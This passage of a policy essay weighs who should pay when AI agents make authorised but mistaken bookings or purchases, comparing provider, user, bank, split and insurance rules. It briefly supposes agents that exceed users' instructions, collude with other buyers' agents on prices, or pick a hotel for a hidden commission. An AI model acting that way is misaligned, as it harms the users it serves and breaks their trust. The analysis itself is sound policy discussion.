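The hotel case is harder. The family could have asked for a short walk to the beach, but only if it had thought to. The provider handles thousands of beach holidays and can learn that most people want to be near the beach, so it could make the agent ask about distance or show the driving time. The provider can therefore more easily prevent a loss when the preference is common, and the family can when it is unusual, such as wanting a room far from the lift. *Hadley v Baxendale* drew a similar line, leaving the mill to bear a loss that the carrier had no reason to expect.

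The airline changed the baggage terms, so it could have flagged the change in a standard format at almost no cost. Without that flag, every provider would have to write software to spot such changes in every airline's offers. The airline should therefore pay if it obscured the change, and the provider should pay if the airline flagged it clearly and the agent accepted anyway.

Adjudicating each complaint this way could easily cost more than the bags. Calabresi also counted the cost of running the system, which is an argument for fixed rules for common mistakes, even if they sometimes put the loss on the wrong party.

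### Making the provider pay

*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks. There is a good case for this view, because the provider chooses the model, designs the agent and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. It can also spread the cost of the remaining mistakes across its customers by raising prices, which would add at most $2 to each trip in the example above.

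The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 already contains a rule of this kind. A company that agrees to arrange a package holiday is liable for errors made during the booking, unless the traveller or an extraordinary event caused them. If a court treated the travel start-up as such a company, a European family could claim for the flights.

The main objection is that providers would protect themselves by making their agents ask for confirmation at every step, which would return the work and the risk to the user. The attorney's rule also wouldn't cover the hotel, because nobody gave the agent an instruction it could exceed. And if the model itself misread the dates, the start-up would pay for a fault it can't fix and would recover little from the model developer.

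### Leaving the loss with the user

The case for making users bear the loss is that they choose to delegate, get the benefit, and know best what they want. Bearing the loss also gives them a reason to pick a reliable agent and give it clear instructions. And people who delegate only cheap, repeat purchases don't have to pay higher prices to cover mistakes in other people's holiday bookings.

This argument is much stronger for businesses than for families. The kitchenware wholesaler can test an agent for a month, cap its orders and compare them with the company's sales records. A family books one or two holidays a year and can't inspect the software, so losing money may be the only way it finds out that an agent is unreliable. A rule could reasonably treat the two differently, as US payment law already does.

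### Letting the bank pay first

The bank or card network could instead refund the user and then recover the money from the company at fault. The user would get a quick refund from a company that can afford it. The bank could also combine hundreds of small claims against one provider, while few families would sue over the price of a checked bag.

Britain has adopted part of this approach for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The victim authorises the payment, just as the family authorised its holiday. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each bear half. The EU's provisional deal on new payment rules, reached in November 2025, takes a similar approach when criminals impersonate a bank. The bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from an online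 platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

Banks can act against fraud because one of them holds the criminal's account, but they have much less power over an agent's choices. PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A bank that must pay for mistakes it can't see would have another reason to block agents, as some already do. Bank liability makes more sense if the bank receives the user's conditions before it pays, as American Express plans to do.

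### Dividing the loss by function

A fourth proposal makes each party responsible for what it controls. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) mainly consider who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account on someone else's platform. They favour a certification scheme under which the platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being software. If the agent booked through the family's own airline account, their suggested division of liability would work roughly as follows.

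| Party | Main responsibilities | What it might owe for the holiday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's provider | Actions outside the agent's authority, missing logs, misleading claims about compliance | The flights on the wrong weekend |
| Platform (the airline's site) | Shutting out certified agents unfairly, careless login security | Nothing |
| Account holder (the family) | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings | Nothing, unless it dismissed a warning |
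| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failing to update standards after a known risk | Possibly something, if it ignored a known fault with dates |

This gives each party a reason to prevent the failures it can control. But under the rules in the table, nobody clearly owes anything for the hotel. The account holder is responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, and the provider mainly for an agent that exceeds its authority. Neither clearly bears the loss when the request is honest but vague and the agent stays within its authority. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule.

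Control can also overlap. In an example from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will pay suppliers. The business using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and then a dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) also favours allocating responsibility by level of control, such as the wallet or the mandate, but says it is unresolved how to separate those levels.

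### Requiring insurance or a bond

A rule that makes the provider liable is of little use if the provider cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A start-up with $50,000 loses no more from a $5 million mistake than from a $50,000 one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Zhang and Xu suggest that high-risk providers could be required to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for the same reason, and the Package Travel Directive requires tour organisers to have security in case they become insolvent.

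Drivers can buy the insurance they need, but a provider may not be able to. Some insurers exclude AI altogether, and the industry's own plan recommends excluding faults in the underlying model. A law requiring full cover now could close many small providers, including good ones. Lawmakers could start with a modest bond for refunds and raise it as insurers gain experience. The bond would pay for occasional wrong bookings, though one faulty update could exhaust it in a week. Even with compulsory insurance, lawmakers would still need a rule on what the provider owes.

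### Vague requests and careless users

Courts could read an ambiguous mandate against whoever wrote it, as they do an ambiguous insurance policy. A mandate drafted by an agent would count as written by its provider, so if the agent wrote "near the beach" without asking how near, the provider would bear the loss when the agent booked somewhere a 40-minute drive away. Providers would object that a disappointed customer could claim to have meant almost anything. A fair limit would be to protect only meanings that most customers would share.

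Guaranteed refunds could also make users careless. A family that will get its money back has less reason to read the summary. Some customers would also blame the agent for purchases they regret. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, considers honest mistakes and buyer's remorse a bigger challenge with agents than traditional fraud, and expects them to produce many more chargebacks.

Britain's fraud rule limits carelessness by letting banks deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent. Neither provision applies to a victim whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. For agents, a $50 deduction would discourage trivial complaints and still refund the family $1,950 of a $2,000 loss on flights. They would get nothing back for a $50 bag, which seems acceptable for the sake of a simpler system.

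### Whose side is the agent on?

Suppose the distant hotel pays the provider a 15% commission and a hotel on the beach pays nothing. The agent might choose the distant hotel because of the commission, and the disappointed family wouldn't know why. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now, but Wagman points out that business models change. She proposes a duty of loyalty, with enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves, how its provider discloses paid influence, and how outsiders can check that the agent followed the user's mandate.

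Shoppers already seem to have doubts about AI agents, judging by PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). In *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) warns that referral fees and paid placement could become established outside financial regulation before oversight catches up.

Wagman's model is the regulation of brokers and investment advisers. Under a 1940 act, US advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first and disclose conflicts. Brokers, who typically earn money on each trade, had a looser duty until June 2020, when the SEC's Regulation Best Interest took effect. It requires brokers who recommend an investment to an ordinary customer to act in that customer's best interest, disclose important conflicts and limit incentives that could distort the advice. A broker's duty generally applies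 at the time of the recommendation, while an adviser's lasts throughout the relationship. An agent that watches prices for weeks and then buys without asking is more like an adviser with permission to trade.

An agent paid by the other side may get its customers a worse deal. The broker Robinhood charged no commission and earned much of its income from trading firms that paid to handle its customers' orders. In 2020 the SEC found that Robinhood had misled customers about these payments, and that its worse prices had cost them $34.1 million even after counting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

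Disclosure may not be enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high exaggerated the value, and exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Software may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but its users would still struggle to correct for a bias of unknown size.

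A ban on commissions would be stricter. At the end of 2012, the UK stopped investment companies from paying financial advisers commission on new sales. Advisers now charge clients directly, and only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to Mills. Fees aren't the only reason so few people use it, but a similar ban for agents could put some people off using them. A less drastic remedy would be to have auditors switch the commissions in a test and see whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the provider could owe users the difference, even for a preference the users never wrote down.

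### Can the companies write the rule themselves?

Wagman argues that private standards work well for identity, credentials and payment flows, because every company benefits when the systems are compatible. She considers them weak on liability, because every company would rather someone else bear the loss.

Events so far mostly support her. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard, though rivals, are both working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Liability has been handled differently. *When the Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Pays?* (efiglobal) describes a private framework that divides liability three ways but assigns none to Sarvam, the AI company whose software interprets the customer's request, although most errors will probably start there.

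The card networks are a serious counterexample. They have long had rules for which bank or merchant bears the loss from a disputed charge, including the EMV liability shift, although no member wants to pay. They also promise most cardholders zero liability for unauthorised charges, while federal credit card law allows up to $50. A network can set these rules because it earns fees from the whole system, so it gains when people trust cards even if a particular member loses, and because a bank or merchant that rejects the rules can't use the network.

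The law also helped the networks. In 1970 Congress limited cardholders' liability for stolen cards to $50, so the industry had to bear most of the loss and only had to decide how to divide it. No such law applies when an agent buys the wrong thing, so the network can leave that loss with the cardholder, who has no say in its rules.

British banks introduced a voluntary code for fraud refunds in 2019. Some banks never joined, and in 2022 the share of losses that individual banks refunded ranged from about 10% to more than 90%. The code had tested the idea, but customers' protection depended on which bank they used. Parliament then required the payments regulator to make refunds compulsory.

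The law could therefore set a minimum level of protection for users and let the networks decide which companies pay for it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already sets one such minimum. It lets users reverse certain errors, and contracts can't override that right, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains. A new law could require a refund when a booking doesn't match a date the user gave, and let industry decide the format of the record.

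Deciding who certifies agents raises the same problem. Zhang and Xu note that platforms know their own systems best but may use safety rules to exclude competitors, and that a government body may be too slow. When a platform competes with the agents, Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors who apply published requirements under public oversight.

### What regulators have proposed

By early December 2026, no regulator in the United States, the UK or the EU appeared to have proposed a specific rule on who pays when an agent makes an authorised but wrong purchase.

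US federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance over the past year, and in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Congress has mostly asked questions. In June, Representative Bill Foster expressed concern about whether the law was ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong (Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026)). FINRA has told brokers to watch for agents that act beyond the authority their users intended, Fortune reported. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. His position keeps responsibility with people and companies but doesn't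 specify which of them should bear it.

Some states are more active. Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). Her department is still working out how those protections apply to agents (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*). California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*). The inquiry could restrict what banks put in their terms, but it wouldn't by itself make an agent's provider pay.

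The UK has the most detailed plans. The FCA said in March that it would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents (Payment Expert (2026)). In July the UK government asked in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) whether to update the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments. As worded, the liability example would not cover the family's holiday, because the family authorised every payment.

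Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for how agents get authority, how others identify them and who is accountable for them. He prefers to develop the standards through Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data, although it may take longer to mature than the agents. Those standards could cover an agent that switches savings accounts, but probably not one that chooses a hotel. A protocol for the whole economy could cover both, but Mills recognises that creating one might be beyond the FCA's powers. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association expected the government's response to its consultation by the end of 2026 and FCA policy statements in 2027 or 2028.

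The EU's new payment rules deal mainly with fraud and access to payment services, so they would not help a family whose agent chose badly. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to harm them. The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and academics, has drafted model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. They treat the assistant's actions as the consumer's own, but would require suppliers to disclose conflicts of interest. The rules have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them.
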